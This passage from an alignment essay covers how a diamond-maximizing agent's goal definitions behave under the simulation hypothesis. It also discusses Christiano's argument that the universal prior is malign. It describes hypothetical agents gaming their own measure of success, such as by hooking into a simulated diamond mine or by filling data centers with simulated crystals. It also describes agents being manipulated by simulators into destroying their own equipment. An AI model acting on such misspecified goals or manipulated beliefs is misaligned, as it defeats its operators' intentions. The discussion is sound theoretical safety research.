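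The two verdicts are consistent because they rely on different intensions. When we ask what "mass" refers to if our own world is a simulation, we are asking about its primary intension, so it refers to whatever plays the mass role there. When we ask about a simulation that someone might build, we have already settled which world is actual, so we use the secondary intension, under which "mass" keeps the referent it has in the actual world. Chalmers compares the switch to a Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations.

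If there are several simulations, the mass role may have several realizers, so Chalmers adds that "mass" refers to the property that plays the role *for us*. It governs the objects we observe and causes the relevant experiences in us. Applied to diamond, this gives:

| | Crystals in the ground here | Crystals in a simulation that people here build | Crystals in a world that simulates ours |
|---|---|---|---|
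| If our world is not a simulation | Diamond | Not diamond | No such world |
| If our world is a simulation | Diamond, made of bits | Not diamond | Not diamond |

AIXI-atomic got the bottom row almost completely wrong, because it counted only crystals in the world outside the supposed computer.

The choice of reading makes a large difference to what an agent builds. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that its world is a simulation, and can either turn a ton of graphite into diamond or build a computer that simulates a thousand tons of diamond. The expected amounts of diamond, in tons, are:

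| What "diamond" refers to | Press the graphite | Build the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Under each hypothesis, whatever plays the role for us | 1 | 0 |
| Anything that plays the role anywhere | 1 | 1,000 |
| Only crystals that are not made of bits | 0.8 | 0 |

On the first reading, the agent presses graphite and doesn't need to find out whether it lives in a simulation. On the second, it fills data centers with simulated crystals. On the third, it also presses graphite, but it no longer cares what happens if its world is a simulation. If the evidence for a simulation became strong, its choices would depend on less and less likely hypotheses, as AIXI-atomic's did.

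The second reading is right for some words. Chalmers thinks that anything with the right causal organization is a computer, so a simulated computer is a real one. Philosophers who define mental states by their roles tend to think that a silicon copy of a brain could have the same mental states as the original. An agent meant to protect people might therefore need to count simulated people, even though one meant to make diamonds should not count simulated diamonds. The programmers have to choose a reading for each word in the goal.

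"For us" must also specify a time. Chalmers says that people who have only recently entered a simulation may be wrong about what is in front of them, because they spent most of their lives outside it. An agent that kept redefining "diamond" based on its current surroundings could connect itself to a simulated diamond mine and conclude that it had succeeded. The thousand pictures would prevent this, as long as the agent kept the originals and continued to ask what had caused them.

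A simulated world differs from an unsimulated one in ways an agent might notice. A processor carries out every interaction, the laws may have exceptions, and someone could turn the simulation off. Chalmers argues that none of this matters to whether things have mass. Even if we discovered that mass is not fundamental, or that the law of gravitation holds only in our part of the universe, we would still say that stones have mass. Programmers should therefore be careful about putting "fundamental" into the definition of a carbon atom, because an agent using that definition could conclude that a simulated world contains no diamonds.

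A simulation might also leave things out. Chalmers describes a macroscopic simulation, which models large objects in detail and the microscopic world only as far as necessary. In such a world, he thinks, we could say that objects have mass but might have to deny that microscopic objects exist. The Ramsey sentence that defines diamond by six protons and shared electrons would then be false of an ordinary diamond ring. The older chemist's description, which relied on charcoal, graphite and diamond, would still fit. If the simulation filled in microscopic detail whenever someone looked, an agent using the six-proton definition could, by its own measure, increase the amount of diamond by putting gemstones under a powerful enough microscope.

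### Christiano's distant minds

So far, the simulation hypothesis has been harmless to an agent with the right definition, because pressing graphite makes diamond whether or not the world is a simulation. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how it could become dangerous. His argument is about the universal (Solomonoff) prior, which AIXI uses. In this prior, each hypothesis is a program that outputs the agent's data, and a program *n* bits long has a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ.

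The hypothesis programmers would hope for is a program that simulates our universe and reads the data from the agent's camera. The program has to include the laws of physics and an address for the camera. The laws may be short, but picking out one camera on one planet could take many bits.

A rival program might simulate a different universe with simple laws, in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants work out that agents in other universes use this prior to make decisions. They simulate such an agent's surroundings and write its camera data where a short program would read it. If the rival program is 20 bits shorter than the ordinary hypothesis, it has about a million (2²⁰) times the weight. It predicts the same data, so no evidence counts against it until the inhabitants change the data at an important moment. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu summarizes the argument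 as the claim that many programs contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will try to influence the prior and succeed.

*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* includes Christiano's later retelling of the argument from the inhabitants' point of view. They discover that a very small program describes their physics, and suspect that someone elsewhere is using that program as a hypothesis. They don't know how the program produces its output, so they try many methods, such as unusual high-energy experiments and patterns of matter the size of stars. Even a slight interest in trying is enough, because a 1 percent chance that they make the attempt would lose the hypothesis only about 7 bits (2⁷ is a little over 100).

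In the comments, Michael Cohen objects that the inhabitants have no way to learn how their program writes its output. In his example, the program has 80 output instructions with three possibilities each, so there are 3⁸⁰ (about 10³⁸) combinations, and intelligence doesn't help the inhabitants guess the right one. Christiano replies that most combinations produce garbage, which the inhabitants can ignore, and that they can try to control many of the others at once. They only need to do better than an ordinary camera, which nobody designed to be easy for a program to find.

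*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection. No program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does. But no real agent can use it exactly either, which leaves open whether the malign prior argument works for approximations.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), by a former skeptic of the argument, finds no obvious flaw in its logic. The universal prior includes no assumption that its data comes from a robot or a computer, so a robot's camera is one of many possible sources in the universe, including the inside of a star. A program that simulates another universe, whose inhabitants simulate only decision-makers, needs much less information to specify the robot. The essay also lists conditions that might not hold: the other universe has to be simple, produce life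 fairly early and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants have to care about influencing other universes. Each important moment that passes without their interference is evidence against them. The author guesses that the prior is probably not dangerous in practice.

Kosoy and Appel take the threat more seriously and cite it as one reason for abandoning hypotheses about an agent's data. Their hypotheses describe the whole universe, so they don't need to specify separately where the camera is, and the rival loses its main advantage. Whether this would protect an agent that has to learn from experience is still an open question in the theory.

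The threat remains even with a good definition of diamond. If the rival hypothesis is true, "diamond" correctly refers to the crystals in the inhabitants' simulation, but the inhabitants control what happens after each action. Suppose the agent gives the rival hypothesis a probability of 0.999, and under it, flipping a switch produces a thousand tons of diamond. In the ordinary universe, the switch only destroys a press that would have made one ton. Flipping it scores 0.999 × 1,000 = 999, and leaving it alone scores 1, so the agent flips the switch. If the ordinary hypothesis is true, the agent loses its press and gets no diamond.

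The size of the ordinary universe might protect the agent. If the inhabitants stopped each simulation soon after the important moment to save computing power, few diamonds would be at stake in it. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.999 to being in a simulation with one ton at stake, and 0.001 to being in the ordinary universe with a million tons at stake. It would then compare an expected 0.999 tons with an expected 1,000 tons and act as though its world were ordinary.

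To offer the agent more diamond than the ordinary universe does, the inhabitants would have to keep running the simulation and fill it with diamonds. The computation needed would depend on how the programmers had defined the goal. If the definition required fully simulating every nucleus and electron, each additional ton would take an enormous amount of computation. If a coarse simulation of hard, clear stones were enough, it would take much less. A goal defined over the agent's sensor readings would take the least, because the inhabitants would only have to send the right data.
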